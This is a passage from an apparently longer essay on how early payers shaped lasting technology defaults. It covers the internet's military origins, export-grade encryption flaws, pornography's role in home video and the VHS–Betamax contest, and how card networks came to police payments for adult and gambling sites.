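ARPA was also paying for radio and satellite networks, whose speeds, delays and error rates differed from those of telephone lines. In 1973 Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf began designing a way to connect them all. In the resulting design, the Internet Protocol (IP) gives every computer an address and every packet a standard header containing its destination address. Routers, the machines that join networks together, read the header and pass the packet on. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs on the computers at each end, where it numbers the data, acknowledges what has arrived and resends what hasn't. The networks in between can therefore be unreliable and very different from each other. The designers had mainly military networks in mind, though they noted that civilian ones had many of the same problems.

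ARPA paid groups at Stanford University, Bolt Beranek and Newman and University College London to turn the design into working software. But ARPANET sites already had a protocol called NCP and little reason to replace it. The Defense Department made TCP/IP its official standard in March 1982, according to the Internet Society (2016). Postel's *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (1981) required each organization to start writing software for its own computers by January 1, 1982, and scheduled the whole network to switch over a year later.

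Cerf spent almost five years getting people to write TCP/IP software for as many operating systems as possible before he pushed for a deadline for switching from NCP. Cerf (2009) recalled in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* that the network's managers could block NCP across the whole network and did so twice during 1982 to prove it. Any site that didn't switch would lose its connection. The threat was workable because ARPANET had only a few hundred computers, and most of their owners depended on the same department for money.

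Outside ARPANET, TCP/IP spread mostly because it came with the University of California at Berkeley's version of Unix. ARPA paid the university to build it in. Research departments liked Berkeley Unix because they could read and change the source code. It ran on the inexpensive VAX computers many of them used, and later on workstations from Sun Microsystems. ARPA also funded an MIT group that wrote a version of TCP for the IBM PC.

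Only ARPA's contractors could use ARPANET, so in 1980 NSF began planning a network for other computer science departments. It followed this with the much larger NSFNET, which linked its supercomputer centers and then regional networks of universities. Dennis Jennings, whom NSF hired to run NSFNET, decided early on that the network would use TCP/IP, so universities that wanted access had to use it too. The National Research Council credits ARPANET's early users with giving IP "an important early lead over competing approaches". In Arthur's model, a payer can create this kind of lead before most users have arrived.

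### Identity, metering and payment

For a long time, ARPA gave its contractors free network service. It also had no elaborate procedures for controlling access, even though the Defense Department worried about unauthorized use. Bolt Beranek and Newman list both among the reasons for ARPANET's success, because people could experiment without justifying the cost. The project's largest surprise was email, which Ray Tomlinson adapted for the network in 1972.

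This arrangement gave the designers little reason to build in proof of identity. The sending computer writes its own address on each packet, and a router following the basic protocol doesn't check it. The early mail protocol also accepted any sender's name. When ARPA knew every organization on the network, pranksters were easy to find and risked losing their jobs. Later, when anyone could join, the lack of checks helped people send junk mail and disguise attacks. Engineers have since added ways to check a sender, but many are optional.

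The protocols also have no standard way to bill for carrying a packet. An internet provider can measure how much data passes through a customer's connection, but IP doesn't divide the cost among the networks that carry the data. The protocols don't let a user attach money to a request either. The Web's designers later reserved an error code, 402, for payments, but they never defined how it should work.

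Telephone companies and national postal and telephone authorities made a different choice when they developed packet networks in the 1970s. They expected to send bills, and packet switching is compatible with metering, so they provided for it. Their common standard, X.25, set up a connection through the network for each session, and the caller could ask the other side to pay, as with a collect call. Operators typically charged for time and volume. France's Minitel service, which ran over an X.25 network, put its charges on the telephone bill.

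The internet's designers also had a military reason for leaving out billing. David Clark of MIT, who led the development of its protocols for much of the 1980s, listed the designers' goals in order of priority in a 1988 paper. Keeping communication going when parts of the network failed was near the top, and accounting for the use of resources was last. Clark explained that in wartime people care more about getting resources into use than about recording who used them, and that designers of a commercial network would have reversed the order.

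Trust among users also doesn't fully explain the lack of encryption. Baran's 1960s design encrypted data on every link and again between the two users, and his volume on secrecy assumed there would be spies inside the system. ARPANET, an unclassified research project, left out this encryption. Cerf has said that he worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) on a secure version of the internet in the 1970s, but that its cryptography was classified and he couldn't share it with the university researchers.

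These omissions may not all have been mistakes. A charge for every packet would have discouraged the experiments that produced email, and the lack of identity checks has protected dissidents as well as criminals. But the internet's first funders didn't have to weigh these benefits against the harm from fraud and junk mail, which mostly affected later users.

### The ban on commercial traffic and the origin of the Web

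NSF's acceptable use policy reserved the NSFNET backbone, the main long-distance part of the network, for research and education. A company's researchers could use it for open scholarly work, but not for business. NSF would have struggled to justify giving companies a subsidized network, because its budget was for research and education.

The ban applied to NSF's lines but not to TCP/IP, so companies could build their own networks with the same protocols. Providers such as UUNET and PSINet did, and in 1991 several set up an exchange where their customers' traffic could pass between networks without crossing NSFNET. The same year, a consortium of IBM, the telephone company MCI, and Merit (the Michigan organization that ran NSFNET) added a privately owned backbone for commercial services.

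Stephen Wolff, who ran NSFNET from 1986, wanted companies to take part because the network couldn't keep growing on NSF's money alone. NSF initially helped pay for regional networks on the understanding that private operators would eventually take over the costs. In April 1995 the last restrictions on commercial traffic ended and NSF closed its backbone, a decision that Defense Media Network attributes to the rapid growth of commercial services.

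The ban left no lasting default, but it may have helped preserve others, such as the lack of built-in payments on the internet. While it was in force, nobody could run a shop over the main US research network, so engineers had little reason to add payments to the protocols. By the time shops arrived, millions of computers were using protocols without them. The economist Shane Greenstein asks how institutions with so little interest in markets could produce inventions worth so much to companies a few years later. Part of the answer may be that universities had many kinds of users and computers, so a network that worked for them was already fairly general-purpose.

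CERN first released the Web in 1991, while the ban was still in force. Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau developed it at CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva funded by European governments. Physicists came to CERN from many institutions with incompatible computers, and often took what they knew with them when they left. The Web gave every document an address and let any author link to it.

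Physicists sharing information did not need to charge each other or ask permission to link, and the Web required neither payment nor permission. CERN gave up its rights to the Web software in April 1993. A few weeks earlier, the University of Minnesota had said it would charge some users for Gopher, a popular rival system, which drove many developers away. Also in 1993, Marc Andreessen and colleagues at an NSF-funded supercomputer center in Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that let people click through pages with pictures. The National Research Council estimates that almost 30 million computers were connected to the internet by January 1998.

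### Why the OSI mandate failed

In the late 1970s the International Organization for Standardization began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of network protocols that no single company would control. By the mid-1980s many governments and computer makers expected OSI to replace TCP/IP. *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks*, a 1985 report by a National Research Council committee, advised the Defense Department to adopt OSI's equivalent of TCP alongside TCP and eventually to use only the OSI protocol. In 1987 the department announced that it would do so.

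The US government published the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) in 1988. From August 1990, federal agencies had to ask for OSI protocols when buying new network equipment and services that the profile covered. Several European governments had similar rules. But federal agencies kept using TCP/IP, and the US government dropped the requirement in 1995.

GOSIP required agencies to buy OSI software but not to use it. An agency could order a computer with both OSI and TCP/IP software and never switch on the OSI software. It could also apply for a waiver, which was easy to justify while there were few OSI products.

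OSI products arrived late and were expensive, partly because of how the standards committees worked. Telephone authorities wanted the network to set up a connection for each session, as X.25 did, while many computer makers preferred independent packets. The committees included both. They also defined five classes of transport protocol, the layer that corresponds to TCP. Two suppliers could each follow the standard and still make products that couldn't communicate. The internet's engineers wanted to see working software before approving a standard, and they gave their documents away, whereas the International Organization for Standardization sold its own.

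By then TCP/IP's lead was also growing quickly. About 28,000 computers were on the internet at the end of 1987, and about 313,000 by October 1990, two months after the GOSIP rule took effect. A new user who chose TCP/IP could reach all of them. The government was paying for much of this growth because NSF was connecting universities with TCP/IP. At the same time, its own purchasing rule required agencies to ask for TCP/IP's rival.

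Like the COBOL rule, GOSIP pushed manufacturers to supply something they could also sell to civilian customers. But GOSIP, like the Ada rule, came too late. By 1990 researchers already had a common network. Some parts of OSI survived where TCP/IP had no equivalent, including the format of the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

### Encryption and the limits on its export

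While some agencies funded the internet, others limited how well its users could protect their messages. Until 1996 the US government controlled most strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a license to export it. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the licenses. From 1992 companies could get quick export approval for software with secret keys of 40 bits or fewer.

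Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and exported one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker to try them all. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break the encryption of one message from the export version in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 128-bit key would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

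Inside the United States, the government tried to persuade people to use encryption that investigators could unlock. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. The government ordered about 9,000 Clipper telephones from AT&T to get the market started.

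Almost nobody else wanted a Clipper device, because using one was voluntary and people could already get encryption software without a government key. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a device that American officials could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the system. Each device sent a block of data that identified it to investigators, but only a 16-bit checksum protected the block. Only 65,536 checksums are possible, so a user could try random blocks until the receiving device accepted a false one, usually in less than an hour. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

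The government relaxed most of its export limits in January 2000, but the weak ciphers stayed in use. The protocol that secures web connections included an "export" mode so that American and foreign software could communicate. Many website operators left this mode on, often because it came with their server software and caused no visible trouble.

In March 2015 researchers showed how to exploit export-grade encryption with an attack called FREAK. An attacker who could alter traffic between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit public key, the longest that the old export rules normally allowed. Browsers should have rejected a key they hadn't requested, but several major ones had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker could work out the matching private key in about seven hours with roughly $100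 of rented computing, and could often reuse it because many servers kept the same key for long periods. More than a third of web servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including the one hosting the NSA's public website.

Logjam, which researchers published two months later, used the export version of Diffie–Hellman, another method for agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the protocol itself, because the server's signature didn't cover the encryption strength the two sides chose. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same few 512-bit prime numbers. After about a week of preparatory computing for one prime, the researchers could break each connection that used it in around a minute. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

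Export-grade encryption is one of the clearest examples of a lasting default in computing. The government stated its need in published rules, American customers had stronger encryption at the time, and the weak version was still usable 15 years after the rules changed. The harm is also easier to show than with QWERTY, though only an attacker who could alter traffic in transit could exploit the weakness. The limits lasted longer than Clipper or GOSIP because they applied to sellers, who couldn't legally ship the stronger encryption abroad and so built the weaker version into software that everyone used.

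### How much the military origin explains

In their December 2024 essay *Trust Issues in AI*, Schneier and Sanders call the internet's military origin "a historical curiosity, not an indication of its essential capabilities or social significance". They argue that the military, universities and companies shaped the internet in turn, and that it flourished only after companies took over.

Their claim fits the uses of the internet well. ARPA wanted to share computers and got email, and CERN's physicists weren't planning for online shopping. The Defense Department couldn't replace its own protocols with the ones it preferred. Davies's work also shows that civilians would have developed packet switching without the military. Historians don't agree on a single origin. *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors, Hackers* reviews four histories of the internet, which give different weight to inventive engineers,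 government managers, the Cold War and the culture of the 1960s.

The claim is weaker for the internet's design. Schneier and Sanders also write that the internet was designed to survive a nuclear war, which is true of Baran's proposal but not of ARPANET. TCP/IP's designers did want the network to keep working when parts of it failed, and Clark's account links both that priority and the neglect of billing to the military setting. Both lasted after defense money stopped mattering, and companies that later wanted to charge or identify people had to add their own systems. The telephone authorities, by contrast, needed to bill customers from the start and had built charging into X.25 in the 1970s.

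## Pornography and the spread of home video

No government agency paid to put video recorders in people's homes. The California company Ampex built the first practical recorder in 1956 and sold it to television stations for more than $50,000. Japanese companies spent the next twenty years making recorders smaller and cheaper, but Sony's first Betamax deck for American homes still cost about $1,300. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, only 209,000 American homes had a videocassette recorder (VCR) in 1977. That was under 1% of homes with a television.

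It was hard to make money on recorded tapes when so few machines were in use. By the mid-1980s, a major distributor could justify releasing a tape that would ship about 3,000 copies, according to Waterman's *Prerecorded Home Video and the Distribution of Theatrical Feature Films*. Selling 3,000 copies in 1977 would have meant selling one for every 70 households with a recorder, compared with one for every 3,000 or more such households by 1984.

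The first tape sellers therefore needed customers who would pay a lot, and people who watched pornography had an unusually good reason to, because tapes let them watch it at home. Otherwise they had to visit an adult cinema and risk meeting a neighbor, while people who liked westerns could see them at an ordinary cinema or wait for them to come on television. In the Los Angeles Times' 1985 article *Women Form Big Market for Hard-Core Porn Tapes*, a 50-year-old teacher said, "It's the privacy that makes it fun." About 15 years earlier, she had worried that someone would recognize her at an adult cinema.

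Hollywood was wary of the VCR because it could copy films and television programs. Universal sued Sony for copyright infringement, and the Supreme Court didn't rule for Sony until 1984.

### Explicit tapes' share of sales

The best-known figures come from Jonathan Coopersmith, a historian of technology at Texas A&M University. According to his figures, as reported in American Heritage's *When Sex Drives Technological Innovation*, explicit tapes went on sale in 1977, a year before Hollywood's regular releases, and made up more than half of all recorded tapes sold over the next few years. Their share had fallen below 25% by the mid-1980s. The gap may have been shorter than a year, because Andre Blay, a Michigan distributor, also began selling Hollywood films on cassette in 1977.

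Other sources support the later figure. Waterman estimates that adult films made up 14% of the wholesale trade in recorded cassettes in 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Beta Losing Ground to VHS in Battle of Formats*, from April 1985, puts them at about 14% of sales and 25% of rentals for the previous year. Rentals are a better guide to what people watched because they made up at least 80% of transactions at most video shops. By then, five of the ten best-selling tapes on the newspaper's chart were exercise videos.

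Coopersmith (2000), in *Pornography, videotape and the Internet*, argues that pornography becomes less important in relative but not absolute terms as a technology matures. Waterman's sales figures allow a rough check. Dealers bought $75 million worth of recorded cassettes in 1979 and $400 million in 1983. If explicit tapes made up half of the 1979 total and 14% of the 1983 total, spending on them rose from about $38 million to $56 million, while their share fell by more than two-thirds because spending on ordinary films grew much faster. *The Brave New Ancillary World*, a history of Hollywood's newer markets, shows that home video grew from 7% of film revenue in 1980 to 38.6% in 1990.

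Even if most recorded tapes were explicit, they were a small part of home video, because most people bought a VCR to record television. Dealers took 2.6 million recorded cassettes and 10 million blank ones in 1979, so if half the recorded tapes were explicit, they made up about a tenth of all cassettes. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no recorded tapes, according to *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992). So at most a quarter of owners bought explicit tapes, although others may have rented or borrowed them.

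Patchen Barss, who wrote *The Erotic Engine*, says in a passage quoted in Digital Trends' *Does porn still have the power to push new tech* that pornography's customers paid enough for machines and tapes to keep the tiny market viable for everyone from manufacturers to rental stores. That is plausible for the stores and tape distributors but doubtful for the manufacturers, since Japanese factories were already making more than a million home recorders a year in 1978, mostly for people who wanted to watch a program later. Pornography probably did more to speed the arrival of video shops than of the VCR.

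Something similar had happened with home movies. After the Second World War, camera stores quietly rented out pornographic 8mm films, and a government report on obscenity credited these films with helping to sell projectors and screens.

### Why VHS beat Betamax

Barss attributes Betamax's failure to its short recording time. He looked into the popular story that customers chose the rival VHS format because JVC allowed pornography on it while Sony kept it off Betamax, and he concluded that the story was a myth. An executive at E! Entertainment, an American television channel, repeated it to Macworld magazine in 2006.

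Both formats used half-inch tape and took much of their design from the U-Matic, a bulkier Sony machine that had sold mainly to schools and other institutions. Sony wanted a smaller cassette for the home, which left less room for tape. Running a tape more slowly makes it last longer, but the recorded tracks must then be narrower, which somewhat reduces picture quality.

The first Betamax recorded for only one hour, so RCA, a leading American television brand, turned it down. RCA had tested 200 recorders of its own design with customers in 1974 and concluded that customers needed at least two hours. VHS, which recorded for two hours, went on sale in Japan in October 1976. Sony matched it five months later, but by then RCA wanted a machine that could "record a football game", which takes at least three hours. Matsushita, JVC's parent company, put 70 engineers on the problem and doubled VHS's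 recording time to four hours in two months.

| Year | Longest recording time, Beta (hours) | Longest recording time, VHS (hours) | Beta's share of the two formats' production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1 | not yet on sale | 100% |
| 1976 | 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 1977 | 2 | 4 | 56% |
| 1978 | 3 | 4 | 40% |
| 1979 | 4.5 | 6 | 39% |

The recording times are the longest available at the end of each year. All the figures come from Cusumano and colleagues, who think alliances and factories mattered more than any feature. Sony was reluctant to build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names, and in 1975 it turned down Hitachi's request for a license. JVC supplied Hitachi and Sharp with finished machines and let its partners help refine the design. After RCA chose VHS in 1977, General Electric, Magnavox and other American brands followed, expecting RCA's format to become the standard.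 By 1978 the VHS group could make 126,000 recorders a month and the Beta group 65,000.

Barss is therefore right about recording time, but much of its effect on Betamax came through RCA's decision. Picture quality mattered less than Betamax's admirers believe. Hall (2026), in *Adult movies were not the reason Betamax really lost the video wars*, puts the original Betamax at about 250 lines of horizontal detail and VHS at 240, and Sony gave up that advantage when it doubled Betamax's recording time.

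The pornography story does badly on all three tests of a lasting default. It does badly on the documentary test because people at the time wrote about other things. RCA and Matsushita objected to the one-hour limit. Lennon (1980) compared the formats for the Canadian government in *Report on Home Video* and credited Beta with a clearer picture and VHS with longer tapes. Sony did say that it wouldn't permit adult films on its equipment, but Hall suspects that this referred to Sony's own tape-copying service, and independent companies copied pornography onto Betamax anyway.

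In 1983 VHS had 74% of VCR sales in Britain and 75% in the United States, even though British law was much stricter about hard-core films. If such films were the reason to buy VHS, it should have done worse in Britain. The comparison isn't perfect, because Britain's big television rental chains also had agreements with VHS makers.

The third test is whether the design outlasted its payer. VHS remained the standard long after explicit tapes had become a small share of sales, and Sony itself began making VHS machines in 1988. But a design's lasting use is evidence of a payer's influence only if the payer helped choose it.

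Pornography may have helped VHS beat Beta in a smaller way, as part of the stock of recorded tapes in rental shops. That stock mattered in the 1980s, when shops carried more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, and new customers bought VHS machines because shops carried more tapes for them. But VHS had already passed Beta in 1978, and Cusumano and colleagues think it would probably have won without the rental boom, only more slowly.

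Arthur's model of lock-in shows why early buyers don't necessarily determine which design wins. In the earlier example, a customer who bought 30 units of one design decided the winner. If 30 early customers split evenly between two designs, both makers sell 15 units sooner, but neither gets a lead. Pornography was available on both formats, so its buyers could speed up the adoption of home video without favoring VHS. Even an uneven split might not have been decisive. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, simulated the American VCR market under different conditions and found no number of users that would have guaranteed victory (an "irreversible critical mass").

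Each format also had an owner, unlike the technologies in Arthur's model. Liebowitz and Margolis expect an owner to support a design's early adoption in return for later profits. JVC did support its partners, but according to NYU Stern's teaching case on the contest, JVC earned little on its investment because it had shared the technology so openly.

In the 2000s, many people again expected pornography to decide a format contest, this time between high-definition discs. They predicted that HD DVD would beat Sony's Blu-ray because adult studios preferred HD DVD, but Blu-ray won. The study *Pushing technological progress by strategic manouevring* attributes Blu-ray's win to maneuvering by its corporate supporters. HD DVD had reached the market first, and its products were cheaper.

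### Webcams, streaming and broadband

Pornography had a similar early role in some later technologies. In 1978 a business reporter called it an "open secret" that sex was the biggest market for home video cameras. That description no longer fit once families were using camcorders to film birthdays. Sexual services also made up a large part of the early traffic on Minitel.

Adult companies were among the first to charge for live video on the internet. According to Coopersmith, as cited in American Heritage, one of them, Virtual Dreams, put half of its $700,000 monthly profit into improving its interactive technology. If the figure is right, that was over $4 million a year at a time when few other businesses could sell video online. Playboy invested in digital watermarks, hidden marks that help a publisher trace copied pictures.

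But engineers outside the industry had already produced the basic designs. In 1991, computer scientists at Cambridge University set up what is usually described as the first webcam to see whether their coffee pot was full, and they connected it to the Web in 1993. Cornell University released its videoconferencing program CU-SeeMe in 1992, and early internet audio streaming carried radio programs and baseball. Adult sites gave people a reason to improve and sell such tools, but it is hard to find a feature of today's video calls or streaming that exists because those sites needed it.

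The evidence that pornography sold broadband connections is weak. Digital Trends points out that explicit video was available online around 2000, when film studios were holding back for fear of piracy. But its availability doesn't show that people subscribed to watch it, and many subscribers also wanted faster connections for sharing music.

The evidence that pornography's share fell is better for the Web. In *From E-Sex to E-Commerce* (2002), Amanda Spink and colleagues classified samples of searches on Excite, then a popular search engine. Sexual searches fell from about 17% of the total in 1997 to under 9% in 2001, while searches about commerce, travel and jobs rose from 13% to about 25%. Web use grew so much in those years that the number of sexual searches probably still increased.

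Pornography's early use of a technology can also deter other companies. Digital Trends suggests that pay-per-view films on cable became so associated with pornography in the 1990s that mainstream studios looked for other ways to sell their films. This is one writer's judgment, but any company that wants families as customers would have a similar worry.

Customers' willingness to pay didn't last either. Richtel (2007) reported in the New York Times that free and amateur material online was cutting into sales of adult DVDs. American sales and rentals of adult videos fell from $4.28 billion in 2005 to $3.62 billion in 2006, according to NetFamilyNews' summary of the story. This 15% decline was absolute, so Coopersmith's rule that pornography loses only relative importance may hold while a technology is growing but not afterwards.

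### How reliable the industry's figures are

Almost all of these sales figures are estimates from inside the trade. Waterman took the 14% share from a trade newsletter and a brokerage firm, and the Los Angeles Times relied on unspecified industry reports. Waterman's figures for distributors' market shares leave out adult titles. Most adult companies were private and published no accounts.

Sellers and buyers both had reasons to hide sales. In 1985 video dealers in Arizona, Ohio and Washington faced legal action for offering explicit tapes, and customers may not have been honest with survey-takers. Police forces believed that organized crime controlled much of the distribution, although most FBI field offices couldn't confirm it. All this would make the official totals too low. Adult companies, on the other hand, benefit from looking large and innovative, and high figures also help campaigners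 against pornography.

The decline in explicit tapes' share of sales is probably real, because the reported drop is so large. Even if the true share in 1983 was 28%, double the reported 14%, it was still well below the "more than half" reported for the late 1970s. That earlier figure is less reliable, since the market was tiny and a few unrecorded shipments could have changed it.

Estimates of the whole industry's size are less reliable. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research center on the internet, quotes a 2001 New York Times Magazine article that valued American pornography at $10 billion to $14 billion a year and credited the lower figure to a 1998 study by Forrester Research. Dan Ackman of Forbes found the same year that Forrester had studied only online pornography, which it put at $750 million to $1 billion. He estimated the whole industry at $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion.

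Such numbers still circulate. CounterPunch's *Porn is Still Legal* (2025) repeats an industry "truism" of the 1980s that no major new entertainment medium could succeed without a strong adult component. It also says, without giving a source, that there are nearly 25 million pornographic websites, or 12% of the total. Those figures imply a total of about 208 million websites, which is roughly how many there were in 2010, but by 2025 there were more than a billion.

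## Pornography, gambling and the rules of online payment

Websites selling pornography had to collect money from customers they never met, so they could not take cash as a video shop could. Gambling sites had the same problem. Both came to depend on payment cards, and therefore on banks and card networks that could refuse to serve them.

### Why the Web had no payment method

Web servers send a three-digit code with each reply, such as 404 for a page they can't find. The long-unused code 402 is for payment. In Tim Berners-Lee's early specification, the server would list the ways it could charge, and the browser would repeat its request with the user's payment details. The 1997 standard dropped this outline.

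Besides a message format, online payment needed someone to hold the money, catch thieves, and sign up buyers and sellers at the same time. DigiCash, the best-known company to try this with electronic cash, went bankrupt in 1998. Card companies already had both buyers and sellers. Visa and Mastercard designed a system called SET, in which software would prove the buyer's identity, but few people installed it. Most sites instead asked customers to type in a card number over an encrypted connection, much as mail-order companies asked for one over the telephone.

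Code 402 had no real use until 2025, when the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the network company Cloudflare built systems that let software pay for web content automatically.

### What a disputed payment costs

The bank that gives a customer a card is the issuer, and the bank that handles card payments for a merchant is the acquirer. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between them and sets the rules. Many merchants also use a processor, such as Stripe, which connects them to an acquirer.

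When a customer types in a card number, the request travels along this chain to the issuer, which approves or declines it within seconds. Approval means the account exists and has enough money or credit, but it doesn't prove that the person typing is the cardholder. The merchant usually gets the money a few days later, minus fees.

The cardholder can dispute the payment with the issuer, usually for up to 120 days. They might say that a thief used the card, that the goods never came, or that the merchant kept charging them after they canceled. In this reversal, called a chargeback, the issuer takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant and adds a fee. The merchant can send evidence, such as a delivery record, and if the two sides still disagree, the network decides.

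In a shop, the issuing bank normally bears the loss from a counterfeit card if the merchant read the card's chip. Online, the merchant normally bears the loss from a stolen card number unless the issuer confirmed the buyer's identity, for example with a code sent to their phone. Merchants' share of all US debit card fraud losses reached 49.9% in 2023, while the banks' share fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3%, according to Federal Reserve figures in PaymentsJournal's *Merchants Are Bearing the Burden of Debit Card Fraud*.

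Suppose a site sells a monthly membership for $30, pays $1 in card fees and owes its processor $20 for each dispute. Visa adds a charge if a merchant has at least 1,500 disputes and fraud reports a month and they exceed a set share of its online payments. TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* gives that share as 2.2%, falling to 1.5% in April 2026. The charge is $8 per dispute or fraud report, according to *What enforcement fines are in place under the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program*, a help page from the processor Checkout.com.

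| | Undisputed | Disputed | Disputed, merchant over Visa's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Card fees | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Chargeback | – | −$30 | −$30 |
| Processor's dispute fee | – | −$20 | −$20 |
| Visa's charge | – | – | −$8 |
| Left for the site | $29 | −$21 | −$29 |

If the site takes 100,000 Visa payments a month and loses disputes over 2,000 of them, it exceeds the limit and keeps $2.784 million instead of $2.9 million. A business that sells pictures can survive losing 4% of its income, but a shop would lose the goods as well.

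Visa's earlier rules were harsher on a site like this. According to Chase's (2022) guide for merchants, the charge would have been $50 per dispute, or $100,000 a month, with another $25,000 a month from the seventh month. After a year, the site could have lost the right to take Visa cards. PayPal's *Visa Programs* adds that Visa could put a merchant in the strictest group just because of its type of business.

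If a merchant closes or runs out of money, the acquirer has to cover the merchant's chargebacks, so it has a reason to refuse risky merchants.

### How adult sites got paid

Customers of adult sites disputed a lot of charges. Some had forgotten to cancel, and others denied a charge when a spouse saw the card statement. American Express stopped handling payments for adult sites in 2000, citing the number of disputes, and many acquirers also refused to accept the sites as clients.

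From the late 1990s, outside billing firms such as iBill and CCBill took card payments on behalf of thousands of small sites. They often kept more than 10% of each payment, several times the fee an ordinary shop paid, and held some of the rest for months in case of chargebacks. They also handled cancellations and put a discreet name on the customer's statement.

Most sites sold monthly memberships, because a single sign-up could bring in many payments. They found members by paying referral fees to other website owners, either a fixed sum for each new member or a share of what that member spent. The billing firm tracked who had sent each customer and divided the money.

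Adult sites used memberships and referral fees early and heavily, but they didn't need to invent them. Magazines had sold subscriptions for centuries, the music shop CDNow was paying for referrals in 1994, and Amazon started doing so in 1996. Since these businesses chose the same methods without depending on pornography, the methods owe little to it. The billing firms are a better candidate for its influence. Most acquirers refused adult sites, so a few specialists could decide which ones got paid.

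### PayPal drops gambling

PayPal, which launched in 1999, let people send money by email. It charged the sender's card or bank account and credited the recipient, who didn't need an account with an acquirer. This suited small sellers on the auction site eBay, who brought in about 60% of PayPal's business. Bergstein (2002), reporting for the Associated Press, put online gambling at nearly 8% of PayPal's revenue and said it could reach 15% in 2003.

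In July 2002 eBay agreed to buy PayPal for about $1.5 billion in shares and announced that PayPal would stop serving gambling sites. Those sites brought in 8% of PayPal's revenue, which mattered to a company that had only recently made its first quarterly profit. But eBay's executives were worried about the legal risk, and giving up the gambling income protected the rest of PayPal's revenue.

New York's attorney general argued that processing online bets was illegal in his state, and PayPal settled with him for $200,000 in August 2002. In March 2003 a federal prosecutor in St. Louis accused PayPal of breaking the USA Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law passed after the September 11 attacks. He proposed that eBay give up everything PayPal earned from casinos between October 2001 and July 2002. The Los Angeles Times' *EBay's PayPal Is Accused Over Gambling Transfers* puts gambling at 6% of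 PayPal's revenue for 2002, a lower share, probably because PayPal left the business before the year ended. PayPal settled the federal claims for $10 million in July 2003.

Gambling gave PayPal useful early income, but it is hard to name a feature that PayPal built for gamblers and kept.

### Merchant codes and the 2006 gambling law

Banks were already blocking bets by then. An acquirer gives each merchant a four-digit category code, which is sent with every payment request. The code for betting is 7995, and an issuer can automatically decline any online payment with that code.

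GAO's *Internet Gambling* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the card companies used this system. American Express and Discover, which dealt with both cardholders and merchants, refused gambling outright. Visa and Mastercard provided the codes and let their member banks decide whether to block gambling payments. Many large US issuers blocked them because the legal status of online betting was unclear and gamblers often didn't pay their card debts.

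The blocks didn't stop every payment. Some gambling sites used the wrong code to disguise their payments, and some foreign acquirers still accepted the sites as merchants. Gamblers could also pay through a company like PayPal, and then the issuer couldn't always see what the money was for. Even so, analysts at the investment bank Bear Stearns forecast that the banks' voluntary blocks could cut the industry's expected growth in 2003 from 43% to 20%, and its expected revenue from $5.0 billion to $4.2 billion, a loss of about a sixth.

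The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of October 2006 banned gambling businesses from taking payments for illegal online bets, and required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules making payment companies block those payments. The rules became mandatory in June 2010 and allowed card networks to comply by using merchant codes. Congress left it to other federal and state laws to define which bets were illegal. But it protected banks from lawsuits over payments they blocked in the reasonable belief that a bet was illegal, so a bank that wasn't sure about a bet was safer refusing the payment.

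Investors reacted before any rules existed. PartyGaming, a poker company listed in London that earned about three-quarters of its revenue in the United States, lost 58% of its market value on the first trading day after Congress passed the bill. It stopped taking American bets when the president signed the law. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker, which had no public shareholders, stayed and took over many of PartyGaming's customers. In April 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of both companies and several payment processors, alleging that they had disguised bets as purchases of jewelry, golf balls and other goods from invented shops. The law changed who ran online poker, but its effect on how much people played is hard to measure because the companies that stayed were private and based abroad.

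The blocks also outlasted the ban in some places. When New Jersey legalized online casinos in 2013, many issuers kept declining payments to them because the code didn't separate legal bets from illegal ones. The networks later added codes for licensed gambling, but each issuer could still refuse the payments.

### Pornhub and the rules of 2021

Card companies next used their power to change how a website published videos. On December 4, 2020, the New York Times reported that Pornhub, which let anyone upload, was hosting videos of child abuse and rape. Within a week, Visa and Mastercard had blocked their cards on the site. Pornhub had already announced a ban on uploads by unverified users, and a few days after the cutoff it removed all of those users' existing videos. Its library shrank from about 13.5 million videos to fewer than 5 million.

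In October 2021 Mastercard extended similar requirements to every adult site that took its cards. Sites had to verify the age and identity of uploaders and performers, review videos before publication and resolve complaints within seven business days. Acquirers had to certify that their merchants complied. The subscription site OnlyFans had announced in August that it would ban explicit content, blaming its banks, but reversed the decision within a week.

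A lawsuit has since tested how responsible Visa is for the businesses whose payments it processes. Serena Fleitas, whose boyfriend had uploaded videos of her to Pornhub when she was a child, sued Visa and Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in 2021. *Visa must face claims it profited from Pornhub video of child* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) reported that a judge had refused to dismiss her main claims. In *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity* (2022), Visa's chief executive, Kelly, rejected the ruling but suspended payments to MindGeek's advertising arm because of it. Among MindGeek's sites, Visa cards would work only on the studio sites, which used professional performers.

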